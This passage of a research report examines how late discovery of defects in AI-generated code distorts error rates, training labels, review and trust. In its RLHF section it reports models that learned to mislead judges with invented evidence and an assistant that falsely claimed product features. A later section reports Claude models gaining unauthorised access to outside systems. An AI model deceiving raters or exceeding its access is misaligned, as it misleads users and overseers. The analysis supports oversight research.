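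Spending more time on a task is associated with catching the error, but it is unclear which causes which. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they missed it. Some of the extra five minutes must have gone into fixing the defect. Participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they caught it (62% against 43%), which is a better clue because it would fit reading and thinking.

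Software engineers often recommend small changes because a reviewer can take them in completely. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which the size and spread of a change affected how well reviewers found defects. Keeping changes small isn't enough to ensure that reviewers catch errors, though, since every silent defect in the programming experiment was in a single short function.

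### More work for the same reviewers

In a survey of 322 Japanese IT engineers, nearly 90% said that AI-generated code had increased their review work, often by more than three hours a week. The figure comes from OECD's *AI-Generated Code Increases Engineer Workload and Software Defects in Japan*, an AI-generated summary of press coverage, so it warrants some caution. It is also self-reported, while other evidence is based on engineers' behavior.

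*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects for AI research and development. By June 2026, human reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted pull requests as reviewers had written in early 2024. For pull requests without AI, the figure was 46%, so AI authorship can't fully explain the drop. The rate would also fall if reviewers wrote the same number of comments on longer changes.

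The evidence conflicts on whether humans review AI-generated work at all. In the same projects, people reviewed about 80% of pull requests made without AI throughout the period, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor. For developers who operate fleets of agents, the review rate fell from about 50% to below 30%. But in Agarwal and colleagues' wider sample, the share of merged agent pull requests that received any human review rose from under 50% in mid-2025 to about 86% in early 2026, the usual level for human pull requests.

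Agarwal and colleagues read this as the opposite of the habituation that Yu, Jia and colleagues reported. Both can be true, since a project may start to review every agent pull request but give each one less attention. In 40.1% of agent pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had set the agent its task. If that counts as independent review, agent code gets more independent review than human code; if it doesn't, agent code gets less.

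Reviewers with too much to read look for shortcuts. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that some developers who find agents' code hard to review use test results as a guarantee that it is correct, but code with a silent defect can pass its tests. Other reviewers use a second AI system for part of the reading, which may not free much attention for serious errors. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI-written reviews led expert developers to more minor issues but no more severe ones, and saved no time.

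If the hypothetical team's reviewers spent 10.8 minutes on each of 1,000 proposals, as the successful participants did on their small functions, they would need roughly 180 hours a month. At 5.8 minutes each, they would need about 97 hours. Both totals are probably too low because real changes are often larger. If the team's agents doubled their output, the reviewers would have to spend more hours or read faster.

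Better accuracy does not necessarily make up for a higher volume of decisions. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency that receives three times as many applications because of AI, while better screening halves its error rate. The agency still makes one and a half times as many harmful approvals as before.

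## How does late discovery distort measured reliability?

The hypothetical team could measure an AI system's reliability in practice on any day by dividing the number of accepted changes that turned out to be wrong by the total number accepted. This counts only the defects that somebody has recognised by that day. Other errors in recent work will be found later, so a recent record makes the system look more reliable than it is.

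### Eight discoveries out of fifty

Of the 1,000 changes that the team merges each month, 50 are defective, and a defect stays hidden for six months on average. How many of the 50 come to light by a given date depends on how the individual delays vary. The simplest assumption is an exponential distribution, under which people are as likely to discover a still-hidden defect in its twentieth week as in its first. The share discovered within t months of the merge is then

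share discovered = 1 − e^(−t/6)

where e is about 2.718 and 6 is the average delay in months.

| Time since the merge | Defects discovered, out of 50 | Apparent error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 8 | 0.8% |
| 3 months | 20 | 2.0% |
| 12 months | 43 | 4.3% |
| 24 months | 49 | 4.9% |

Every row describes the same 1,000 changes, and the true error rate is 5% throughout. Measuring over a longer period only partly corrects the underestimate. If the team pools everything it merged in the past twelve months, it has discovered about 341 of 600 defects. The measured error rate is then 2.8%, still too low because much of the pooled work is recent.

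Real delays may follow another pattern. Suppose half of the defects take one month to discover on average and the other half take eleven. The overall average is still six months, but the team now discovers 18 of the 50 in the first month and only 42 within a year. Discoveries slow sharply after the first few months, so the team could easily conclude that it has found nearly everything. The pattern affects how far early counts fall short, but they are too low in every case because the count for a given batch can only rise, unless a reported error turns out to be a false alarm.

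### A false improvement

Now suppose the team has replaced its AI model and wants to know whether the new one is better. It compares changes the old model wrote a year ago with changes the new model wrote last month. Both models get 5% of their changes wrong, but so far the team has found errors in 4.3% of the old model's changes and 0.8% of the new model's. The error rate therefore seems to have fallen by more than 80%.

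A worse model can also look better in this comparison. If 10% of the new model's changes were defective, its measured defect rate after one month would be 1.5%. It would look as bad as the old model only if 28% of its changes were defective.

Comparing the two batches at the same age removes this bias. The old model's batch also showed 0.8% at one month, which the team can check if it recorded the date of each discovery. But this comparison covers only the errors that people find within a month. The studies that searched for follow-up fixes within 30 days of a merge have the same strength and limitation.

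### The correction that epidemiologists use

Health authorities have a similar problem during an outbreak, because they learn of many cases days or weeks after the patients fall ill. Nowcasting means estimating how many cases have occurred but not yet been reported. The method in *Nowcast-It*, a set of nowcasting tools, goes back to a 1986 proposal for estimating insurance claims. Statisticians later applied it to HIV/AIDS, Ebola and COVID-19.

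The hypothetical team could start with a table of its defects, with one row for each date of occurrence and one column for each length of delay. In the version below, the team merges each month's changes on the first day of the month, and the record ends on 30 April.

| Merged on | Discovered in 1st month | 2nd month | 3rd month | 4th month | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 8 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 24 |
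| 1 February | 8 | 6 | 6 | | 20 |
| 1 March | 8 | 6 | | | 14 |
| 1 April | 8 | | | | 8 |

Anyone who reads only the last column will think defects have fallen by two-thirds since January. Epidemiologists call such a table a reporting triangle, after the shape of the filled cells. *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data* points out that adding up only those cells makes the totals systematically too low. *Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England* describes estimating the empty cells as completing the triangle to make a square.

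The simplest correction, which *Addressing delayed case reporting in infectious disease forecast modeling* sets out, is a division:

estimated total = number reported so far / share expected to have been reported by now

After one month, the team has discovered 8 defects and expects to have discovered 15.4% of them, so it estimates 8 / 0.154 = 52. After three months it gets 20 / 0.393 = 51, and after twelve months 43 / 0.865 = 50. (The small differences come from rounding to whole defects.)

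Early estimates are unstable. Discovering 5 or 10 defects in the first month instead of 8 could easily happen by chance, but the correction turns those counts into estimates of 33 and 65. After twelve months, a similar amount of chance variation changes the estimate by only about 3.

Finding the right share to divide by is harder. The team can't calculate it from the triangle alone, because January's changes still contain undiscovered defects. If the team treated January's 24 as complete, it would conclude that a third of all defects surface in the first month and correct April's 8 to 24. Every month would then come to 24, which would remove the false trend, but the estimated error rate would be 2.4%, less than half the true rate.

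*Generative Bayesian modeling to nowcast the effective reproduction number* describes the same difficulty with disease data, where statisticians have to estimate reporting delays from the cases reported so far, which leave out the slowest. Survival methods can adjust for this, but they can't reveal delays longer than the longest observation period. In an outbreak, the older rows fill up within weeks, but the team would have to wait two years for a row that is 98% complete. A defect that nobody recognises will not appear in any row.

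### When the new model's errors are harder to notice

The correction also assumes that the new model's defects surface as quickly as the earlier defects the team used to estimate the delays. Suppose instead that the new model's errors are subtler and stay hidden for 18 months on average. The model still gets 5% of its changes wrong, and the team still divides by the old shares. The table shows the result, with the rates calculated before rounding.

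| Time since the merge | Defects discovered, out of 50 | Apparent error rate | Rate after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3 | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| 3 months | 8 | 0.8% | 2.0% |
| 12 months | 24 | 2.4% | 2.8% |

In the first weeks after a merge, the number of errors discovered is roughly the total number of errors multiplied by the time elapsed and divided by the average time to discovery. If one model makes a third as many errors as another, but the other's errors take three times as long to discover, the two models have the same early record, and no formula applied to that record can tell them apart. The difference appears only later, when discoveries level off near 17 for the model with fewer errors and keep climbing towards 50 for the other.

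More flexible versions of the correction let the expected share vary over time or with other factors. They help once some slow discoveries have come in, but there are none yet for a model that went into use last month.

Nobody seems to know how often this happens with real models. On SWE-bench Verified, the original tests were less likely to catch a newer model's wrong patches than an older model's. That is consistent with newer models making subtler errors, but the tests didn't measure how long errors took to discover. The corrected error rate can also come out too high if the team installs better monitoring along with the new model, because errors then surface sooner than expected.

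### Verification latency and dormant defects

Software engineers ran into this problem with defect predictors, which learn from a project's history which changes or files are likely to contain bugs. To train one, researchers need to label every past change "defective" or "clean", and they call the delay before the true label arrives verification latency. *IRJIT* (2022), which presents one such predictor, explains that a change is usually labeled defective as soon as somebody traces a bug to it, and clean if nobody does so within a set waiting time. A clean label is changed if a bug turns up later. Researchers who ignore the delay test a predictor as though it could have learned from labels that did not exist yet, and earlier work that *IRJIT* cites found that this can produce false performance estimates.

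A longer waiting time gives more accurate labels, but for older work. *Detecting Concept Drift for the reliability prediction of Software Defects* (2023) quotes a study by Cabral, Minku and colleagues in which discovery delays ran from one day to over 11 years, with medians typically close to or below 90 days. Cabral and colleagues considered 90 days a good waiting time. But if the median is 90 days, half of the defective changes are still labelled "clean" when the wait ends. In the hypothetical team, about 30 of the 50 would be. With a longer wait, a project's code and habits may have changed by the time the labels are ready. Similarly, an AI model's record is nearly complete after two years, but the team may have stopped using that model long before.

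Much research avoids the problem by assuming that labels arrive instantly. *Stream-based Active Learning with Verification Latency in Non-stationary Environments* (2022) reviews methods that choose which items to have labelled, and notes that most of this work makes that assumption. Finite delays are common in practice but have received little attention. The review calls it "extreme latency" when the label never arrives.

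In *The Impact of Dormant Defects on Defect Prediction*, Falessi, Ahluwalia and Di Penta (2021) measured how much harm wrong "clean" labels do. They call a defect dormant if people discover it several releases after its introduction. This is broader than the "dormant fault" of dependability engineering, because the defect may have been causing failures before anyone discovered it. They used data from 19 open-source Apache Software Foundation projects, with over 4,000 defects and 600 releases, and labelled each class (a unit of Java code) in each release.

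One of the projects was BookKeeper, a data-storage system. Someone labelling its file `BookieProtocol.java` at the end of release 8 would have marked it as free of defects in releases 7 and 8, but after release 11 they would have marked the same two versions as defective, because a bug had since been discovered.

Falessi and colleagues trained 15 predictors twice, once with the labels available at the time and once with the labels as they stood at the end of each project. They tested both versions against the later labels. Median recall (the share of defective classes that a predictor flags) was about 90% lower for the versions trained on the earlier labels. At that rate, a predictor that could have flagged 50 of 100 defective classes would flag about 5. Precision, the share of flagged classes that are defective, did not differ significantly.

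Recall fell so far probably because the wrong labels all err in one direction. Late discovery only makes defective classes look clean, so the predictors learned to predict too few defects. Adding more recent data would not average this out, but removing some of it did help. When Falessi and colleagues dropped the classes labelled clean in the latest release from the training data, recall rose by 41% and precision by 17% on average, compared with using all the data. Dropping those from the last two releases raised recall by 67% and left precision about the same. Dropping them from more releases made precision fall steeply, because the predictors had less data to learn from, and it was older.

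The later labels have errors too. Falessi and colleagues discarded the second half of every project's releases and judged that this left an error of no more than 1%. They also cite their earlier finding that over 25% of defective classes can remain unidentified even after such a cut, which is hard to reconcile with the 1%. The 90% describes how badly predictors learn from wrong labels, not how far a team would misjudge an AI model. The nearest parallel is an AI reviewer that a company trains on its own merged code. If the company treats every change without a complaint as correct, the reviewer learns from hidden defects labeled as good work.

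### Rewarding answers before the consequences are known

Training can go wrong in the same way when people judge an answer before they know what it led to. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which many developers use, people rate or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developers train the first model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. An error that raters would notice only after acting on the answer doesn't lower its rating, and training rewards the error if it makes the answer more attractive.

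*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed this in an early experiment with models that are now old and were small even then. It compared models before and after RLHF on two tasks, answering questions about long texts and writing short programs. The 35 people who judged the answers had three minutes for each one, and the 10 students who judged the programs had ten minutes for each. Both groups earned more for judging correctly.

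After the model's training, the judges approved its answers more often, by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points depending on the reward, and its programs by 14.3 points. The share that was correct hardly changed. On the question task, the miss rate, which Wen and colleagues call the false positive rate, rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the other. On the programs, it rose by 18.3 points. To keep the comparison fair, they calculated these rates only on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

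The models had learned to support wrong answers with selected or invented evidence. Their programs were harder to read, passed the simple tests that the judges wrote, and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for. If training removes the errors that people notice quickly and leaves the rest, a new model's errors will on average take longer to discover than its predecessor's, and the correction for delays fails when this happens. That prediction is an inference, since Wen and colleagues did not follow any errors over time. The programming result also depends on a deliberately weak reward, which a program earned by passing the two simplest tests available. Wen and colleagues chose this reward because people in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

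One remedy is to collect the ratings later, once people know how things turned out. Waiting for real consequences is slow, and exposing people to bad advice on purpose is ethically difficult. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, therefore simulated the consequences and showed them to the rater before asking for a rating. They distinguish two quantities that a rating can reflect:

foresight value = expected benefit, given what the rater believes after reading the answer

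hindsight value = expected benefit, given an outcome simulated without reference to what the answer claimed

A model can raise the foresight value by making the rater too optimistic, but the hindsight value rises only if people make better decisions after reading the model's answers. This holds even if the simulation is inaccurate, because its errors don't depend on those answers.

Liang and colleagues tried this on a shopping assistant. A customer might need a television with 8K resolution and have to ask the assistant which of three televisions has it. They scored the customer's decision as −1 for buying a product that lacked the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable one. Another language model played the customers and raters during training. With immediate ratings, satisfaction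 rose during training while the true score fell below zero, and the assistant learned to claim 8K resolution for televisions that didn't have it.

They then had 200 people use the trained assistants in ten shopping scenarios.

| Feedback used in training | Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | Rating after learning the outcome | True score | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
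| After a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

A company that asks customers for a rating at the end of a chat sees only the first column of ratings, where the worse assistant scores very slightly higher. Using simulated outcomes also helped somewhat on other tasks. On a set of tests for made-up information, it raised the average score from 0.44 to 0.50, while the score with immediate feedback was 0.43.

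These conditions favour the method because the simulator had a list of every product's features and could reveal the truth as soon as the customer bought something. The invented fee function that always divides by 365 would be a harder case. A simulation of its first year in use would show correct bills, and the raters would approve the function. To expose the error, the simulation would have to run through all of 2028 and compare the total with the contract. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long, multi-stage processes will need simulations that adapt to the situation.

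### Deciding how much autonomy to give

An organisation may let an AI system work with less supervision once its record is good enough. Suppose the hypothetical team decides to stop reviewing the AI's changes when the error rate falls below 1%. The one-month record shows 0.8%, so the team stops reviewing. Two months later, the recorded error rate for the same batch has reached 2.0%, and the team has merged another 2,000 changes without review.

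Ending the reviews could then make the record look even better. People who read the AI's new code will sometimes notice mistakes in its older code. If fewer people read it and the average latency doubles to twelve months, the team discovers 11 defects in a batch's first three months instead of 20. The three-month error rate falls from 2.0% to 1.1%, which can look like proof to the manager who ended the reviews that they were unnecessary. The team is invented, but the example fits Wu's observation that failures in the AI assistant lasted longest where nobody was in a position to see them.

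A record can also be too short because it contains too few attempts. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, grouped into families of four closely related ones. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the related questions. Some of this drop is expected, since four independent answers that are each 97% likely to be right will all be right only 89% of the time. For the weakest model, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time was 80 percentage points.

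Late discovery does not affect these results, because every question has a known answer. The results also don't give a general error rate, since Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers were failures to read an image correctly. They matter for autonomy because an agent working unsupervised must succeed nearly every time, and a successful trial shows only that it can do the task. A team that relies on a few recent successes has too few trials to show that consistency, and some of those successes may contain errors that nobody has found yet.

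AI companies also use track records to argue that their models are safe. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic claims that experience with earlier models makes severe, undetected misalignment unlikely in the current ones. (Misalignment means goals or behaviour that the developers did not intend. It differs from ordinary mistakes, but the reasoning about undiscovered problems is similar.) This argument depends on the record of the earlier models, which can change. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the disclosure was based on a scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts that had missed some relevant ones, and in August the company found a fourth incident, dating from January. A much wider search of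 about 481 million transcripts then found no others as severe, so the revised count may well be complete.

A clean result is more reassuring when the check was more likely to find a problem if there was one. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has a serious hidden flaw. If a check would reveal the flaw nine times out of ten, a clean result lowers that chance to about 1%. If the check would reveal it only one time in five, the chance is still about 8%. Waiting for complaints works the same way. For one of the hypothetical team's changes, three months without a complaint lowers the chance that it is defective only from 5% to 3.1%.

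*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written by reviewers from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. They agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If that is right, the same methods could keep producing reassuring results as the models become more capable. The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

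Better methods may take time. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody has settled on a way to measure whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. She adds that a good score on an alignment benchmark is hard to interpret because training may have taught the model to do well on that particular benchmark, much as the models in the RLHF experiment learned to satisfy their judges.

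Assessments of capability can also arrive late. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assessed the models Anthropic had on 15 July, nearly four months earlier. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

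## What does late discovery do to trust?

Trust calibration is the match between how much people rely on a system and how reliable it is. The match can be accidental. If reviewers approve 95% of an AI system's changes out of habit, and 95% happen to be correct, their reliance matches the system's reliability, but they would approve just as many if the system got worse. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes a stricter standard from older research on automation, under which trust is calibrated only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Researchers usually test this by making a system better or worse and checking whether people's reliance changes.

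Reliance can respond only to evidence that reaches people. Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, propose a measure of how badly trust has been calibrated:

trust calibration distance = total reward from the best possible decisions − total reward obtained

The distance is zero if people followed advice exactly when they should have. Suppose the hypothetical team scores one point for each change it judges correctly. Of the 1,000 changes it accepts in a month, 50 are defective, so the distance is 50. A month after the merge, the team has discovered only 8 of the 50, so it would calculate a distance of 8. Henrique and Santos point out that the measure applies only to past decisions. When defects are discovered late, the team also has to wait for the results of those decisions.

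Until the results arrive, the AI's true reliability has little influence on how much the team trusts it. People may take the lack of reported errors for success. Several errors may then come to light at once, and by then the cause may be hard to trace.

### Taking silence for success

People who never learn whether advice was right have to judge it by other signs. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) independently varied how often advisers were right and how often they agreed with the participant. Without feedback, participants' reported trust depended on agreement but not on accuracy. But their changes in confidence after hearing advice reflected both, so they had picked up something about accuracy. Agreement affected trust even when participants received feedback.

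A reviewer who can't see a defect agrees with the change that contains it. If agreement builds trust, a defective change that gets past the reviewer may build as much trust as a correct one. This is an inference, because the experiment didn't involve reviewing AI-generated work.

Agreement within an AI system can mislead people in a similar way. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested AI advice based on more than one kind of data and found that people relied on it more when its parts agreed, although the agreement did not indicate whether the AI was correct. Passing tests offer the same kind of reassurance when a coding agent wrote both the code and the tests, since both can contain the same mistake.

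Prompt feedback can help people judge how much to rely on AI. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who saw the right answers matched their reliance on a language model's advice to its accuracy within a few rounds. According to the same paper, however, such feedback may be rare in practice. It can arrive late for financial or career advice, and may never arrive for some political questions. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) withheld feedback for this reason, to imitate professional work.

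Feedback doesn't always bring people's trust in line with a system's reliability. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* gave people immediate feedback on their performance while the reliability of their automated aid changed. Trust fell in both groups and did not follow the changes in reliability. *CRiDiT* (2026), a system for tracking trust during use, recorded hardly any response from users when the machine got worse, though it logged only 144 steps.

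### An experiment with and without outcomes

Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, compared people who learned how each prediction turned out with people who never did. They ran the experiment twice, with 800 people recruited through one website and 711 through another. Participants read about couples who had met at a speed-dating event and predicted how likely each couple was to want a second date. They then saw an AI model's prediction and could revise their own. The model was correct about 79% of the time and did better than the participants on average.

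Participants were in six groups, three of which saw the real outcome after each revised prediction. Some groups also saw an explanation of the model's predictions. The first two of the 12 couples were for practice. For the other ten, Ahn and colleagues calculated how far each person moved towards the AI:

weight of advice = (final prediction − initial prediction) / (AI prediction − initial prediction)

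If someone starts at 40%, the AI's estimate is 80% and the person moves to 60%, the weight is 0.5. Moving to 90%, past the AI's estimate, gives 1.25, and moving to 30%, away from it, gives −0.25.

Outcome feedback increased the weight people gave to advice by about 0.30 standard deviations in the first run (95% interval 0.16 to 0.44) and 0.27 in the second (0.10 to 0.44). Explanations had smaller, unreliable effects. Feedback improved predictions less than it increased reliance, reducing prediction error by about 0.16 standard deviations in the first run and 0.05 in the second, where the reduction wasn't significant.

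One reason may be that feedback made people's reactions more extreme. The share of predictions that overshot the AI rose from 8.5% to 21.3%, and the share that contradicted it rose from 3.2% to 6.6%. Moderate overshooting still tended to help, but large overshooting and contradiction made predictions worse.

Ahn and colleagues then explored how one prediction affected the next. Among people who received feedback, greater reliance on the AI for one couple went with greater reliance for the next (about 0.12 standard deviations, interval 0.06 to 0.17). The researchers interpret this as trust growing over time, although the figure measures only a link between successive predictions. When following the advice had made a prediction worse, people relied on the AI less for the next one (−0.19, interval −0.30 to −0.09). People without feedback showed neither pattern, presumably because they couldn't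 tell whether the advice had helped.

The hypothetical team is in much the same position for most of its defects in the first weeks after a merge. But the experiment doesn't measure the effect of delay, because feedback came either immediately or never.

### After an error comes to light

People can overcorrect when they learn of an error. After the AI gave them harmful advice, participants in Ahn and colleagues' study relied on it less and made larger errors in their predictions for the next couple. The AI was still the better predictor on average, so many participants would have done better to keep relying on it. Ahn and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which people avoided an algorithm after seeing it fail, and in which failures affected trust more than successes did.

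Fixing an error may add to the effect. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) compared people who corrected a system's mistakes with people who only marked its answers right or wrong. Those who corrected mistakes took a more negative view of how the system's accuracy had changed over time, perhaps because they remembered the mistakes better. A developer who spends a week tracing an old defect might likewise remember it and forget the hundreds of changes that caused no trouble. How people are told about an error can also matter. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) cites evidence that people calibrate their trust better when they learn about a system's limitations and the kinds of errors it makes.

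Late discovery can also make an unchanged AI system seem to be getting worse. Suppose the hypothetical team started using AI in January. It discovers 8 defects in January, 20 in March and 43 in December, although the AI gets 5% of its changes wrong throughout. The number rises because the team is still finding defects from earlier months as well as new ones. In practice, the discoveries may be even closer together, because finding one error prompts people to look for similar ones. No experiment seems to have tested whether ten errors reported in one week damage trust more than ten spread over a year.

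The team may have replaced the model that made the errors by the time it learns about them. People might then lose trust in a new model that doesn't make those errors, or they might assume the problem is fixed and ignore a warning that still applies.

Trust can recover with experience. In *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2021) had people forecast whether a share price would rise or fall, with help from an algorithm that was right 70% of the time. Over 40 rounds, with feedback after each, participants became less reluctant to use the algorithm. They heard about successes as well as failures, but in most workplaces nobody tells a reviewer that a change from last spring is still working. The people who handle incidents may therefore end up trusting the AI too little, while colleagues who never hear of the incidents trust it too much.

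### Blaming the wrong decision

When a company discovers a defect months later, it may not know what to change. If a customer reports the leap-year error in 2028, the company could blame the coding agent, the tests, the reviewer or the agent's instructions. The people involved may have forgotten the details or left the company.

Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied this problem over a much shorter period. They had 26 people each play six naval battle games of up to seven minutes each. Once a minute, players decided how many of five aircraft to send to defend their own carrier or attack the enemy's. One AI adviser recommended a number for defence and another recommended a number for attack. Players could see a running score, but each decision affected the rest of the game, so they couldn't see its full effect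 until later.

Defence timing mattered most in these games. Players scored best when they sent defenders late and gradually, but the defence adviser tended to recommend sending several at once, as soon as the enemy arrived. Attack timing mattered less. After a bad result, players who had attacked early often switched to attacking later, and they changed their timing significantly more often than players who had attacked late. They switched less often after a good result, but that difference was not statistically significant on its own. Players also moved towards more cautious strategies after large losses.

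Parakh and Feigh conclude that the players blamed the wrong decisions, but that may be too strong. After a bad result, players whose defence had matched the adviser's timing changed it more often than the most cautious players changed theirs, so some did reconsider the defence. Parakh and Feigh collected the players' explanations but didn't analyse them, so they inferred blame only from the moves. They also identified the best strategy only from the scores in these games.

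The study can't show that delay caused the misplaced corrections, because no group received immediate feedback on each decision. Players might have made the same corrections even with it, because the game was complicated or because losing makes people cautious.

### Experiments that vary the delay

To isolate the effect of delay, researchers would have to choose at random who learns of an AI system's errors immediately and who learns later. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment with a current AI system.

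The closest evidence is *Impact of Delays and Noise on Strategies and Performance*, a business simulation study in which 249 people ran an imaginary service company, choosing how much to pay staff and how to organise their work. Participants were randomly assigned short or long delays between decisions and results. They practised for four rounds of 24 simulated quarters each, then chose a final strategy. Investing in well-paid, skilled staff was 50% more profitable in the long run than keeping labour cheap, but it cost money before it paid off. People with long delays ended up closer to the cheap-labour strategy and earned less. The effect was clear on average, but the statistical models explained only about 3% to 7% of the differences between people.

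*Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies* (Rahmandad and Gary, 2020) is a fuller version with two experiments. Long delays pushed both general participants and experienced managers towards strategies with quick returns. Delay and uncertainty could also make people stick with the strategy they already believed in. The managers were more confident in their prior beliefs, and did worse than the general participants when those beliefs were wrong.

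Careful review is similar in that it takes effort now, while much of its benefit is the absence of trouble months later. The simulation therefore gives some reason to expect that teams that discover errors after long delays will review too little, although it involved neither AI nor reviewers.

Delay doesn't always harm learning. *Delaying feedback promotes transfer of knowledge* reports experiments in which students in an engineering course applied their knowledge better when feedback on their homework was delayed. But students expect feedback on their homework and know which answer it refers to. A reviewer usually hears nothing about correct changes, and may not hear about wrong ones for years. Whether feedback arrives, and whether people can connect it to a decision, may matter more than how long it takes.

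It also matters whether people know how long the delay is. Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman simulated four learning procedures in 2009. All four found the best solution when the assumed delay was correct, but they learned much more slowly when it was wrong. The hypothetical team would make this mistake if it assumed that defects normally surface within a month, when the average is six months.

### Can reviewers develop reliable instincts?

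Experienced reviewers sometimes sense that a change is wrong before they can explain why. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman, who had long studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who had studied the successes of experts such as fire commanders, agreed on two main conditions for trusting such intuitions. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, and people must be able to learn those cues through long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

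Their examples include nurses in newborn intensive care units, who could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive. The infections produce early signs, and the tests can later show nurses whether their suspicions were right.

Review of AI-generated work only partly meets the first condition. Some errors, such as calls to functions that don't exist, recur often enough for reviewers to learn the signs. Others, such as an invented checksum that looks like any other, have no visible sign. A new model may also make different errors from the old one, so some of what reviewers have learned can go out of date.

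People get prompt feedback on errors that crash a program at once but not on hidden defects, and this combination can mislead them. Kahneman and Klein describe finance professionals and intelligence analysts who get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgements, while feedback on their long-term failures is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". Success with short-term judgements can make them overconfident about long-term ones. Similarly, auditors may be good at checking money owed to a company but much worse at spotting signs of fraud.

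By the same reasoning, a reviewer could become skilled at catching errors that break a program immediately, and feel just as confident about catching errors that take six months to surface. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants were confident about most of the silent defects they failed to resolve. That fits the prediction, but the session was too short to show that years of late feedback caused the confidence.

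Feedback that people distort through their own actions can be worse than no feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century doctor who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He tested his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands, and so infected them. Similarly, when the hypothetical team stopped reviewing, it discovered fewer errors, which seemed to justify stopping.

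Long experience of reviewing AI-generated work is weak evidence that someone can catch hidden defects. Kahneman and Klein wrote before coding agents existed, and nobody seems to have compared reviewers' instincts for errors that surface quickly with their instincts for errors that surface slowly.

### Do organisations learn even if individuals don't?

After a faulty change is discovered, an organisation can investigate, write an incident report and add a check that protects every later change. It then needn't depend on the memory of the reviewer who approved the faulty change, and that reviewer's own trust might matter less.

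There is some evidence for this view. *Learning from failure* reports that people often learn less from being told they were wrong than from being told they were right. But in a rule-based task, this disadvantage disappeared when people received a brief explanation of the rule afterwards, and in some conditions they learned more from failure than from success. A good incident report could provide such an explanation. Wu likewise recorded that an error in the AI assistant did not recur after the developers turned the lesson into an automatic scan.

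Organisations still have to work out what caused a result. *Effect of Delays on Complexity of Organizational Learning*, a 2008 simulation study, found that the complexity of learning grows exponentially with the length of the delay. For example, if a team makes one yes-or-no decision a month about how it uses AI, a result that arrives after six months could reflect any of 64 combinations of decisions, and one that arrives after twelve months could reflect any of 4,096. The results for managers in Rahmandad and Gary's experiments also suggest that experience doesn't solve the problem.

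Incident reports seem better suited to preventing a repeat of an error than to deciding how far to trust an AI system. A company needs to understand the leap-year error to prevent a repeat, but to calibrate its trust it also needs to know how many other changes were correct and how many errors remain undiscovered, which an incident report doesn't contain. There is therefore a stronger case that organisations learn about known kinds of error than that they learn how reliable a system is overall. Even for known kinds of error, the evidence is limited to experiments on individuals and one small system observed over a few weeks.

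### What developers say and what they check

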